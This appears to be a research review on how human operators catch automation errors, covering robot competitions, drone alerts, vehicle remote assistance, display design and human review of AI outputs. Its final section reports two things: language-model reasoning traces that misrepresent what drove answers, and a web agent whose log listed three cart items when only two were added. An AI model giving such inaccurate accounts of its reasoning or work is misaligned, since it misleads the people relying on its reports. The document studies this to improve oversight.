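This result provides very little evidence about the effect of raw data. According to Boston Engineering, all 20 teams had camera views, so there was no team without them to compare against. Nineteen had a point cloud, 18 had an avatar and 19 used some sensor fusion. Only one team used no fusion, so any useful comparison has to be about how much fusion a team used or what kind. Fusion also mixes raw data, such as camera images, with annotations, such as an avatar that shows the computer's estimate of where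 the robot's limbs are.

Even the benefit of fusion is uncertain. Boston Engineering reports that teams whose fused displays had variable perspectives performed better than the others. But fusion and the number of operators made no statistically significant difference. Only simulation before execution did, in which operators preview a planned movement on the avatar before the robot attempts it. Among highly trained teams, those that previewed movements were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. Among teams that the evaluators rated highly for technique, those that previewed movements had more success but also more incidents.

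Teams that differed in their displays also differed in other ways. Every team with a high rating for training used higher levels of sensor fusion, so an advantage of fusion might really come from practice. The robots mattered a great deal too. Some stood on wheels, tracks or four legs and stayed upright without active balancing, while others could topple at any step. The stable robots failed in 2.1% of their attempts at the door, compared with 20.3% for the others. They never fell in 63 attempts at manipulation, while the less stable robots fell in 6.7% of 119. (The significance tests treat repeated attempts by one team as separate observations, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.)

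Taken together, the teams' characteristics did help predict performance. The evaluators used their observations of interfaces, strategy and training to predict each team's score, and were within one point for 71% of teams, compared with 45% for the teams' own predictions and 31% expected from random guesses. But these predictions don't show which characteristic produced the score. To find out what a camera image adds, researchers would have to compare the same trained operators using the same robot with and without the image.

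### What plain cameras revealed

James gives a more specific account of how raw images help. He describes the team from the company TRACLabs, which finished sixth of 16 teams at the Trials and ninth of 23 at the Finals. At the Trials, the team's Atlas robot had poor control of its arms. Gravity pulled the arms below their intended positions, and the joint sensors often reported the wrong angles. The robot never quite reached the positions the operator requested, and the team often did not know where the robot's hand was.

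An avatar alone cannot reveal this kind of error, because the computer draws it from the same wrong readings. If a shoulder sensor is off by three degrees, the hand at the end of an 80-centimetre arm is about 4 centimetres from where the avatar shows it, so the hand may appear on screen to surround a valve that it has missed.

The most useful sensors for correcting such errors were two side-facing cameras with fish-eye lenses. Their images were badly distorted and hard to interpret, but they showed the robot's hand and the object together. The front cameras had a narrower field of view and were nearly useless for manipulation because they pointed away from most of the space the arms could reach. James describes the operator watching the valve and sending another command if it was not turning well, without first working out which joint was wrong.

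The cameras provided a second source of information with independent errors. A wrong joint angle did not affect the camera image, but it would have caused the same error in a second avatar shown from another side.

James's preference for plain cameras only partly conflicts with the finding about sensor fusion, because the two displays can serve different purposes. A rotatable scene helps an operator plan a movement, for instance by showing whether an elbow will hit the door frame. The TRACLabs operator used the cameras to check whether the arm had carried out the plan. A fused scene can also show when it hasn't, if a recent scan includes the real hand, because the scanned hand and the drawn hand then appear in different places. James says that the team could locate the hand when it was visible in either the point cloud or a camera image. His account comes from one small team whose robot had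 unusually poor joint control, so it can't show how the two displays would compare on a better robot.

A team from the University of Bonn, which finished fourth at the Finals, used cameras to check automated movements (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018, *NimbRo Rescue*). An operator marked the valve's position in a three-dimensional display, and the robot then ran a series of prepared movements. Before the fingers closed, the operators checked the alignment on a camera in the robot's hand and corrected it if necessary. Pushing a plug into its socket took several attempts, and they used the same kind of view to confirm that it was in. They listened through a microphone in the hand to tell whether a cutting tool was running.

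The Bonn operators also noticed an automated error during a cut. The robot was not square to the wall, so its prepared cutting movement left some of the marked material in place. One operator then moved the arm upwards manually to break out the rest. Schwarz and colleagues don't say which display revealed the problem, but the result was visible in the wall, so the operators did not have to infer it from the robot's report that a movement had ended.

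Cameras on the knees of another Atlas robot let its operators compare each planned footstep with the step the robot had taken. Boston Engineering calls this technique effective and notes that the team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, had the only Atlas that did not fall during the Finals. The cameras may have helped, but Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, writing largely about their own robot in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, give other reasons. The team chose not to rush, and its first run ended only about 30 seconds before the time limit. The robot also had an automatic detector that froze it when it seemed about to push itself over. They report that this gave the remote operator enough time to intervene, which prevented several falls in practice and competition.

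Designing that detector involved the usual trade-off between late warnings and false alarms. Warnings based on the position of the robot's centre of mass usually came too late, while those based on the centre of pressure under its feet included too many false alarms. The team instead used an estimate that accounted for the robot's speed and outside forces. Stopping the robot also gave the operator time, which a better picture alone would not have provided, to look at the raw data before the error became a fall.

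Some errors were too small or too recent for the available pictures to reveal. Another robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. An operator might easily overlook such a difference in an image taken from head height. Boston Engineering also saw robots make the right movements for a grasp but close their hands beside the valve, because the point cloud on the screen was out of date. If the camera image is equally old, even a careful check of it won't show the operator that the robot has moved to the wrong place.

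More displays also give operators more to watch. Atkeson and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts and found that each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. They recommend showing as little information as possible. The Bonn team divided the work among specialists for the upper body, the lower body and various support tasks, so one person could watch a hand camera while another moved the robot. A lone operator with the same displays would have to choose between them. Nobody recorded how many robot errors the teams overlooked.

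### A light that the map left out

Vannini, Dubois and colleagues (2025) report in *ASAP-MO* a case in which a robot's camera and map disagreed. They were rehearsing a nuclear inspection in Quebec, with bright construction lights in place of radioactive sources. The tracked robot had a lidar on its body and a camera at the end of its arm. Software registered radiation when the average brightness of a greyscale camera image exceeded 44% of the maximum. It then coloured the matching points in the lidar scan red, orange or yellow according to their distance from the robot.

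The method failed when a light was on the ground close to the robot. The lidar scanned parallel to the ground and collected no points in the camera's view, so the software had no points to colour. In the recorded example, the camera image clearly shows the light, and the brightness measurement confirms it. The detector worked, but its result did not reach the map, where every point is blue, the colour for points that the camera has not seen.

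An operator could catch this error by comparing the map with the ordinary camera image, but not from the map alone. Vannini and colleagues say that operators need to understand this limitation. They also describe a remedy, projecting the readings onto the stored map instead of the current scan, but it was too slow to run in real time.

The example comes from tests at Université Laval in which operators drove the robot within their line of sight, so it does not show that remote operators would notice the conflict. In a real inspection, the camera would show an ordinary patch of floor because radiation is invisible, and that image might falsely reassure the operator. The raw data would be the reading on a radiation meter, and a designer would have to display it beside the map so that operators could compare the two, as they could in the tests.

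Bandwidth limited this project too. The team's first radios, at 5 GHz, had trouble penetrating walls, so the team replaced them with 915 MHz radios, which had a longer range but less capacity. Images and point clouds sent directly arrived only while the robot was in the line of sight. The final system drew both displays on the robot's computer and transmitted a view of its screen. The operator at the base station could see the camera stream and the map together, but not the original data behind either.

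### Drone pilots with alerts and gauges

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens ran a series of simulator experiments that, unlike the competitions and field tests, counted how many automation errors people caught. The pilots in these experiments could always see the raw data. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets. At each target, they circled, moved a camera and answered a question about what they saw. Along the way, they searched for small camouflaged objects and watched gauges for system failures. Each failure lasted 30 seconds unless they reported it sooner.

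One group of pilots had only the gauges. A second also had a sound that announced every failure and was never wrong. The other groups had alerts that the researchers describe as 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone version made three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone version made three misses and one false alarm. Pilots knew whether their alert was perfect and, if not, whether to expect more false alarms or more misses. Some failures occurred during simple flight, which the researchers call low workload, and others while the pilots were inspecting a target or object.

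| | Gauges only | Perfect alerts | False-alarm-prone alerts | Miss-prone alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to detect a failure, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of viewing time on gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
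| Camouflaged objects found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

At low workload, the pilots detected every failure, even with unreliable alerts. At high workload, those with unreliable alerts detected far fewer than those with no alerts. Every group had the same gauges on screen, so the evidence was equally available.

Wickens and colleagues explain the results with psychologist Joachim Meyer's distinction between reliance, which is trusting the system when it is silent and attending to something else, and compliance, which is responding promptly when it sounds an alert. Misses should reduce reliance, and false alarms should reduce compliance. The eye-tracking data broadly support this. Pilots with miss-prone alerts spent more time looking at the gauges when no alert was sounding, and found fewer camouflaged objects. They looked at the gauges within four seconds of an alert. Pilots with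 false-alarm-prone alerts took 16 seconds, more than half the length of a 30-second failure.

False alarms did more harm than misses in this experiment, even though they are easier to disprove. Pilots who had learned to expect false alarms became slow to check any alert, including correct ones.

The miss-prone group watched the gauges more than the group without alerts but gained little from it, detecting 58% of failures at high workload, compared with 92% for the group without alerts. However, the viewing times come from low workload, when every group detected every failure. The experimenters did not report how long the pilots looked at the gauges at high workload, when they missed failures.

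By comparing the delays in looking with the delays in responding, Wickens and colleagues also infer that pilots with false-alarm-prone alerts examined the gauges for about 7.5 seconds before they responded. This estimate is rough because the two measures do not cover exactly the same events. In the group without alerts, the average first look came at 19 seconds but the average detection came at 11.5 seconds, which would be impossible if both averages covered the same failures.

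The groups were small, apparently seven or eight pilots each, since the statistical tests seem to include about 30 in all. The reported p-value for the difference between 42% and 58% is 0.04, but a two-sided test with groups of this size would give about 0.07. The much larger gap between the unreliable alerts and the other conditions is better supported. Wickens and colleagues say that two earlier experiments by Dixon and Wickens, without eye-tracking, produced the same pattern of slower responses after false alarms and weaker performance on other tasks after misses. They also cite an estimate that automation stops being useful below roughly 70% reliability, and the unreliable alerts in this study were well below that.

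The experiment had no group with alerts but no gauges, so it could not measure what the gauges added. No experiment with remote robots, drones or vehicles seems to have made that comparison, but a rough calculation is possible. If the miss-prone alert announced seven failures in ten, a pilot without gauges who reported every alert would detect 70% of failures. Pilots with gauges did better than this at low workload and worse at high workload. With the false-alarm-prone alert, reporting every alert would detect about 90% of failures, whereas pilots with gauges detected 42% when they were busy. The calculation assumes that an alert's misses were spread evenly over the two levels of workload, and it ignores the drawbacks of responding to false alarms. Even so, it suggests that the raw data helped pilots who had time to use it, while busy pilots would have detected more failures by following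 the alerts without checking.

### Clearing a false obstacle for a self-driving vehicle

Remote assistance for automated vehicles can give the operator more time, because the vehicle stops before it requests help. It may have stopped because its software mistook a plastic bag, a cloud of steam or a thin overhanging branch for a solid obstacle. The vehicle keeps a list of the estimated position, size, type and speed of each nearby object, and it will not drive through the false obstacle while that obstacle remains on the list.

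In a method called perception modification, the operator compares the live video with the object list or with boxes drawn from it. If the video shows that the road is clear, the operator deletes the object or marks the area as free. The vehicle then plans its own route and keeps detecting other objects, so the operator never has to steer over a delayed link.

The operator needs the raw data to make this decision. An entry such as "unknown object, 60 centimetres high, 8 metres ahead" could describe a bag or a concrete block, and the software has already failed to identify the object. Without video, the operator could only apply the same rule to every similar entry.

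Operators should have strong evidence before they delete an object, because a wrong deletion removes the vehicle's protection exactly where it detected something. In an invented example, 20% of the objects that stop the vehicle are real obstacles, and hitting one is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The odds that an object is harmless are then four to one before the operator looks at the video. The operator should delete it only if the video raises those odds above 1,000 to one, which requires footage more than 250 times as likely if the object is harmless as if it is a real obstacle. A clear view of a bag blowing about might be strong enough evidence, but a dark shape in a grainy night image would not be.

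Delay can also make a correct box look like a false alarm. If the video arrives half a second late but the boxes show current positions, a cyclist travelling at 5 metres a second will appear 2.5 metres behind the box. An operator who knows the display is delayed can wait for another frame, but someone under pressure to get the vehicle moving might delete the box for a real cyclist. Designers can reduce this risk by matching each box to a video frame from the same moment and letting the operator delete only boxes for stationary objects.

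The Robotics Challenge provides a minor example of a correction that stayed in place after it was no longer needed. Operators placed virtual objects in the three-dimensional scene to show the robot where to find things such as a valve, and most operators had to remove these objects themselves. Boston Engineering saw a virtual valve remain on one team's display while the team worked on other tasks. The valve was only a distraction, because the operators knew the course. In a vehicle, an area an operator has marked as free could become dangerous if a pedestrian steps into it a few seconds later, so the permission to drive through it needs to expire quickly or apply only to the object the operator examined.

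Perception modification does not help with obstacles the vehicle fails to detect, because the vehicle does not stop and request help for them. The raw video may show such an obstacle clearly, but an operator will see it before the vehicle reaches it only if they are already watching.

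## How to lay out raw data and annotations

A designer who shows operators both the video and the detector's annotations must still decide where the annotations go, when they appear, how much they stand out and what form they take. These choices affect different steps in catching an error, and a layout that helps operators catch false alarms can make misses harder to find. Few experiments have varied one of these choices while planting errors for people to catch. Many studies measured how fast people searched or how accurately they located a target, which is only indirect evidence of how well they catch the automation's errors.

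### On the image or beside it

The usual guide to position is the proximity compatibility principle, which Wickens and Carswell set out in 1995. As Warden and colleagues summarize it, information that people have to combine should be close together on the display. Other information can be further apart, and separation may even help when the task requires attention to only one piece.

The principle favours an overlay for catching false alarms, because the operator has to compare each box with the pixels inside it. For catching misses it favours a clean image, since the operator needs only the picture to find a person the detector missed, and the boxes are clutter. Operators need to do both, often on the same frame, which is a good argument for a key that temporarily hides the boxes.

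An overlay mainly helps by saving eye and head movements. In the headset experiment with an arrow, a minimap and a picture of the target, moving the cue about 15 degrees below the centre of view lengthened the average search from 6.5 to 7.3 seconds. Most of the difference came from the picture, which people had to compare with the objects in front of them. Every cue was correct, so the result shows only that people work faster when the things they are comparing are close together.

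Overlays can also cover the evidence. Suppose a person in a drone image measures 10 by 6 pixels and the detector prints its confidence value on a label of 60 by 14 pixels. The label could hide 14 people. A coloured tint causes a subtler loss. If its opacity is α, each pixel on the screen is a mixture:

displayed colour = α × tint + (1 − α) × image

A tint with opacity α multiplies all brightness differences beneath it by 1 − α, so a tint with 40% opacity leaves only 60% of the contrast between a person and the ground. A thin outline a few pixels outside the object, with its label at the edge of the screen, covers much less of the image.

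An overlay also shows misalignment, such as building outlines that don't line up with the roofs on a drone map. In separate windows, the outlines and the map could both look correct.

In *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, Drury, Richer and colleagues tested a related idea, placing drone video in a map. Twelve employees of a technology company watched recordings of simulated search flights and marked the positions of lost hunters on a paper map. One condition showed the video in a fixed window. The other showed the same video at the same size in a three-dimensional scene built from stored terrain data, roughly on top of the ground it showed, with a silhouette of the aircraft in front.

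The marks were off by 54 millimetres on average with the terrain and 66 without it, on a map 250 millimetres wide. These averages include hunters people failed to mark, each of which Drury and colleagues counted as an error of 125 millimetres. For the hunters people did mark, the individual results imply errors of roughly 30 millimetres with the terrain and 43 without it, so the terrain seems to have helped people work out where they were looking. It did not clearly help them spot more hunters, since they missed about three per flight with either display.

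This experiment had no detector, so there were no automation errors to catch. But this type of display should reveal at least one such error, because a road that doesn't line up across the edge of the video means the system has put the video in the wrong place.

Cooper and Goodrich (2008), in *Towards Combining UAV and Sensor Operator Roles in UAV-Enabled Visual Search*, had 21 people steer a simulated drone and mark ten targets among 300 distractors. Three versions of the display showed the video within the map at a usable size. The fourth showed so much of the map that the video was too small, and people had to find targets on a separate monitor. They did worse with this version on every measure except marking the same target twice. The separate monitor was only five inches across, compared with 19 for the main one, which may explain some of the loss. People who pressed a key to leave a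 still picture on the map at the place it showed seemed to cope better than those who didn't.

In an earlier informal study with five people, Cooper and Goodrich showed the video, the flight map and the marks in three separate windows. Each flight showed ten targets, and people made an average of 16.35 marks. They detected the targets easily but couldn't tell which ones they had already marked. A search team would waste time on duplicate marks, even if the person who made them had interpreted every image correctly.

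The designer of a robot with several cameras must also decide how many views to show at once. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Control and Perception Interface Factors* (Ramos, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) compared two layouts with 13 people who used a robot arm and a hot wire to cut a shape out of Styrofoam. Both layouts offered three cameras and a three-dimensional model of the workspace, but one showed all the camera views together and the other showed one at a time.

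People reported less frustration when they saw all the camera views together, by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, and they divided their gaze more evenly between the cameras. Cutting time and cut quality did not differ significantly between the layouts, but with 13 people the experiment was likely to detect only very large differences. In the other layout, people had to click on a camera in the model to change the view, so the extra step may explain their greater frustration.

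The operators mostly watched the two cameras that showed the cut line best. They paid little attention to the model in either layout, and the robot had collisions that the model was supposed to help prevent. Showing several sources of information therefore doesn't ensure that people use them all, and Duley had already found that superimposing two sources doesn't either.

### Before or after the operator's own judgement

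Annotations shown from the start influence where the operator looks first. If they appear later, the operator has already searched the image without them. A third option is to show them only on request.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared these options in two experiments with people untrained in reading mammograms. In the first, 20 people judged 1,000 images in each condition, and 100 of the images contained a cancer. Of these 100, 60 had a red box on the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images. This meant that 60 of the 305 boxes were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.20, while 97% of the images without a box were healthy.

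The first experiment compared showing boxes from the start with showing them on request, and people requested them on only 34% of trials. The second compared showing boxes from the start with always showing them after people had searched the image themselves. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall without making more false alarms.

A simple model shows why the three options could differ. Suppose a reader working alone finds a share h of the cancers, the detector marks a share a of them, and the reader accepts every correct mark. If the marks appear after an independent search,

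share found = a + (1 − a)h

With a = 0.6, as in Kunar's experiment, and an invented h of 0.7, the reader finds 88% of cancers. If marks shown from the start distract the reader, who then finds only half of the unmarked cancers, the total falls to 80%. If the reader instead requests marks on a random 34% of images, the total is 76%. Real readers probably ask more often when they are unsure, but a reader who has overlooked a cancer may feel no doubt and so not ask.

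Order had a similar effect on radiologists in a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues, described in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016). Marks had little effect if they appeared after the radiologist's first interpretation. When the marks appeared together with the image, radiologists were worse at detecting abnormalities and at classifying them as benign or malignant. They mainly overlooked unmarked abnormalities. Searching first seems to have prevented this decline without making the marks very helpful.

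The accuracy of the detector matters too. In an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, marks helped radiologists when the program marked 90% of the targets and made one false mark for every two images. Radiologists performed worse with marks from less accurate programs. The order may therefore matter less with a very good detector, because it leaves few unmarked targets to overlook.

Kunar notes that the US Food and Drug Administration required readers to view the mammogram alone before seeing the marks. Du-Crow and colleagues object that readers may search less carefully if they expect the computer to point out anything they have missed. Their eye-tracking data support this, since readers who knew that marks would follow looked at a smaller part of the image in their first search than when no marks were coming. The first search is thus less independent than the model above assumes. A system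 that records the reader's first answer would at least let a hospital notice if those answers were getting worse.

Some systems show the computer's assessment of a suspicious spot only when the reader clicks on it. Hupse and colleagues found that radiologists detected more masses this way than with automatic marks, but Kunar points out that cancers were common in that study and that readers saw some of the mammograms more than once. Clicking helps readers judge a spot they have already noticed, but it can't help with spots they never looked at.

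Searching the raw data first also takes time. In the earlier example, the hiker detector marked 925 of 10,000 frames. At three seconds a frame, an operator could inspect the marked frames in 46 minutes but would need more than eight hours for all of them. Only the longer search could find any of the 50 people the detector missed. A pilot doesn't have time to search first when a collision warning is about an aircraft 20 seconds away.

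### Hard boxes and graded highlighting

A yes-or-no box discards the detector's confidence. Kneusel and Mozer proposed soft highlighting, which shows that confidence by varying how strongly each part of the image stands out.

In their first experiment, people recruited online searched a grid of 100 handwritten digits for the ten 2s and had 15 seconds to click on them all. A simulated classifier gave each digit a confidence value for being a 2, and digits with higher values appeared darker. The researchers compared six classifiers, from useless to nearly perfect, with a grid in which every digit was the same grey. Twenty-five people completed the experiment.

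People searched faster with better classifiers. Surprisingly, even a classifier with a d' of 0.75, which makes errors on about 36% of items, seemed to help. With it, people took 10.7 seconds to find eight targets, compared with 11.4 without highlighting, and halfway through the trial they had found 54% of the targets instead of 49%. Kneusel and Mozer chose these measures after looking at several, and they advise caution about them. The useless classifier didn't clearly speed people up or slow them down, which is encouraging because misleading boxes often do harm.

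Kneusel and Mozer conclude from seven experiments, the last three with natural images and a real neural network, that graded highlighting improves joint performance more than boxes do. They suggest that people can trust a display that shows uncertainty and can combine it more easily with their own search strategy. Bartlett and McCarley's participants ignored numbers that showed the strength of the aid's evidence, so people may be more likely to use confidence information if it is shown through the image itself.

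When the classifier is badly wrong, highlighting can make a target harder to see. In the digit experiment, a 2 with a low score was pale against a pale background. Kneusel and Mozer found no sign that this slowed people late in a trial, but their measure was an average over ten targets. That average could hide a slowdown on the one or two targets with the lowest scores, which are the ones the detector would have missed.

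Another version of soft highlighting varies colour saturation across a satellite image. In a search for a hiker, this could turn an orange jacket grey because the detector missed the person wearing it. A safer design would leave the original image unchanged and vary the strength of an outline, or let the operator switch to the original with one key. Both designs differ somewhat from the method Kneusel and Mozer tested.

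### Alerts with a stated likelihood

Designers can grade alarms in the same way. A likelihood alarm system has at least two kinds of alert, for example a red alarm when a fault is very likely and an amber warning when it is only possible. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people using such a system responded to fewer alerts overall, but to more of the true ones and fewer of the false ones. The difference was clearest under high workload.

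The Berlin laboratory that ran the chemical-plant experiments tested the effect of adding raw data to alarms. Sixty people worked with either ordinary or graded alarms, and half of each group could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Both systems flagged the same 68 of every 100 containers. The ordinary system gave alarms for all 68, while the graded system gave alarms for 16, 14 of them correct, and warnings for the other 52.

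| Response to alerts | Ordinary alarms | Graded: alarms | Graded: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no raw data available | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked, raw data available | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Accepted unchecked, raw data available | 1% | 63% | 1% |

Without raw data, people made fewer wrong decisions when alerts were graded. With raw data, people made fewer errors than those without it, and the type of alert made no difference to accuracy. Graded alerts still saved time, and people who had them completed more of their other work. At the rates in the table, they made about 54 checks per 100 containers instead of 63, and accepted about ten alarms without looking, of which one or two would have been false. That is a reasonable tradeoff in a factory, but graded alerts here gave people a reason to check less, and they skipped checks on the alarms the system rated most certain.

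*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, reports two further studies that varied the proportions of the different alerts and the effort needed to reach the raw data. The proportions did not affect performance. When the raw data took more effort to reach, graded alerts had no advantage over ordinary ones. This is puzzling, because skipping a check should help more when each check takes more effort. Perhaps people with ordinary alarms also no longer checked every alarm, so the grades didn't save many checks.

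Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit of graded alerts for pilots, but their levels indicated how close another aircraft would come, not how likely the alert was to be right.

When operators have no raw data, a strict alarm may work better than one with more levels. In a later experiment in the same simulated plant, 59 people used a lenient alarm with a PPV of 0.43, a strict alarm with a PPV of 0.69, or a system with three or four levels. People missed the fewest faults with the strict alarm, even though the alarm itself missed the most, because they followed it every time but ignored many alerts from the lenient one. Many people with the four-level system treated it as if it had only two levels. The result could easily be different with raw data on the screen, because a lenient alarm prompts operators to check more of that data.

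In image inspection, the raw image usually stays in view. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), graduate students inspected X-ray images of bags with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The aid gave either two messages, "Danger" and "Safe", or four, with "Warning" and "Possible safe" added for less certain cases. At 70% and 80% reliability, the number of messages made no clear difference. At 90%, students did much better with two messages. With four, their average sensitivity (d') was 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56.

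Uncertainty about the two extra messages explains at most part of this loss. At 90% reliability, only 16 images in 100 came with an uncertain message. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" and tossed a coin for the rest would have a d' of about 2.4. Students must also have overruled some correct confident messages, unless one or two students did badly enough to drag down the average, which is quite possible with only six students at each reliability level.

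With two messages, students' d' was about 70%, 41% and 11% higher than that of the aid alone at the three levels of reliability. This looks like good evidence for keeping the image in view, although Zhou excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, which somewhat inflates the students' advantage.

Zhou also tried a mode that dimmed and hid every image the aid considered safe. Students with the most reliable aid gave this mode the highest ratings for trust. In 100 bags, it would save them from inspecting 66, but three of those would contain a weapon that nobody could find because the images were hidden. The aid's other seven errors would be false alarms, which students could still catch.

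A designer can also tell operators the aid's overall accuracy, but the effects are hard to predict. According to *The message matters*, which studies the wording of messages about possible cancers, Kunar and Watson found that people searched more thoroughly when they believed the aid was less accurate. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* reports that telling readers an aid's accuracy can make their decisions worse. Both could be true if people are more inclined to keep searching when the figure is low and to stop when it is high. The kind of figure also matters. Operators who learned an aid's predictive values relied on it more appropriately than those who learned its hit rate and correct rejection rate, presumably because they didn't have to work out how likely an alert was to be correct.

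### Displays that people can read at a glance

Raw data from gauges can also take different forms. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, distinguishes sensory displays from cognitive ones. On a sensory display, a critical event changes something people can see directly, such as the length of a line, while on a cognitive display it changes a symbol they have to interpret, such as a number.

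In *Target Acquisition with UAVS*, Gunn, Nelson and colleagues (2002) compared the two types of display for drone operators. Participants watched for signs of a threat and, when they detected one, took manual control to find the target. With the sensory display, they detected more threats, made fewer false alarms, acquired targets faster and had a lower workload. More detections with fewer false alarms mean that participants' sensitivity improved, not just that their criterion changed.

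A bar with a mark at the safe limit shows at a glance whether a value is too high, while an operator who reads "417" has to remember the limit and compare. The bar should therefore make it easier to notice when a gauge and an alarm conflict, though Gunn and colleagues did not test this. A number is still better when the operator needs the exact value, for instance to compare two flow rates that differ by 2%.

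They also tried different ways of directing people to the target once they had detected a threat. Visual cues, sounds from the target's direction and touch cues all improved performance by about the same amount compared with no cue. Sound and touch cues don't cover any of the image, so they could reduce clutter, though a sound from the wrong direction may draw attention away from a target just as a misplaced box does.

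### The choices compared

In the table, "misses" and "false alarms" are the automation's errors, and the evidence ratings reflect how well the evidence supports the effect on operators' ability to catch those errors.

| Design choice | Helps with misses | Helps with false alarms | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay on the image | No, and it can hide unmarked targets | Yes, and it exposes misalignment | Clutter and covered detail | Moderate for clutter, weak for catching false alarms |
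| Separate clean image | Yes, if the operator searches it | Less than an overlay | Eye movements and difficulty matching the two pictures | Weak |
| Video set in a map | No clear effect | Untested, but should expose wrong positions | Accurate position and terrain data | Weak, from small experiments on locating targets |
| Several camera views at once | Untested | Untested | Screen space | Weak, with no clear effect on performance |
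| Annotation after the operator's own search | Yes | No clear effect | Time for a full search, and possibly a less careful one | Moderate, from novices and radiologists |
| Annotation on request | Little, because people seldom ask | Keeps unrequested false marks off the screen | An extra step, and lost help when nobody asks | Weak |
| Graded highlighting | Possibly, but it can fade targets with very low scores | Probably, by showing weak evidence as weak | Changes to the raw image | Moderate for search speed, weak for catching errors |
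| Graded alerts | No, because silences stay the same | Yes without raw data; mainly saves time with it | More levels to learn, and fewer checks of confident alarms | Mixed |
| Hiding images the aid considers safe | No, it removes the evidence | Leaves more time to check alerts | Misses that nobody can find | Certain for the lost evidence, untested for performance |
| Bars and shapes instead of numbers | Probably, because changes are easier to see | Probably, for the same reason | Less exact readings | Weak, from one experiment on threat detection |

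## Human review of AI outputs

The operators in the experiments so far checked pictures, gauges and traces. Many people who supervise current AI systems check text instead. A lawyer reads a language model's summary of a contract. A programmer reads code written by an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands or operating a web browser. Someone who asked an agent to find the cheapest student flat in Detroit reads its report. All of them see the system's conclusion and can usually find the less processed material behind it.

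### What counts as raw data

In the table, the output under review takes the place of the annotation.

| Output under review | Raw data | Material that resembles raw data but comes from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a document | The document | Quotations that the model has retyped |
| Answer to a question | The page that the answer cites | The explanation around the answer |
| Agent's report on a task | A record of pages, clicks and commands made by other software | The agent's notes and stated reasons |
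| Code | The requirements, and the results of tests that somebody else wrote | Comments, and tests by the same agent |

This analogy needs the most care on whether the evidence is independent of the model. A contract doesn't change when a model misreads it, but a model's account of its own reasoning comes from the same system as its answer, much as a robot's avatar relies on the same faulty joint sensors as its movements. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that the step-by-step reasoning language models write can systematically misrepresent what drove their answers. Many users don't make this distinction. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine took its responses to be somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached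 its answers. Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

An agent's log often mixes independent records with the agent's own descriptions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used a web agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The participant believed the log entry, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log entry was an annotation of the raw data on the web page.

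The kinds of error found in automated annotations carry over fairly well to AI outputs. An unsupported claim in a summary is like a false alarm, because the reviewer knows which sentence to check, while an omission is like a miss. When Grunde-McLaughlin's participants asked the agent for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, five of the ten lists were wrong, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section. A log records where an agent went, so a reviewer looking for such an error has to work out where else it should have gone.

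Errors are also harder to define here than in drone images, which either contain a person or don't. One participant noticed that they had received only five of the six relevant recipes, but decided that five were enough. A study that scored this as a missed error would measure the participant's standards as well as their attention.

Checking also takes longer than it did for Huegli's airport screeners, who had at most 15 seconds per bag. In a later experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent about a minute on a short factual question if they ignored the sources and just over two minutes if they opened one. In the web agent experiments described below, people took two to four minutes to check a single answer. A long contract or a large change to a program would take much longer.

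### Sources that most people leave unopened

In that experiment, 308 American adults answered eight yes-or-no questions online, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw an answer from "Theta", supposedly a prototype AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half included three links to sources. These features appeared in every combination. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves and gave them no feedback.

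| Participants' answers that were right | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theta's answer only | 67% | 22% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 17% |
| With sources | 73% | 32% |
| With both | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources improved accuracy in both columns, but even with sources and no explanation, people followed about two thirds of the wrong answers.

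Most participants (189 of 308) never looked at the raw data. Each had four questions with sources, and 45 people opened at least one source on all four. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but left them closed. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources. Even if opening a source caused the whole gap, getting everyone to open one would have raised accuracy on Theta's wrong answers only from 27% to 37%, solving a small part of the problem for this kind of question.

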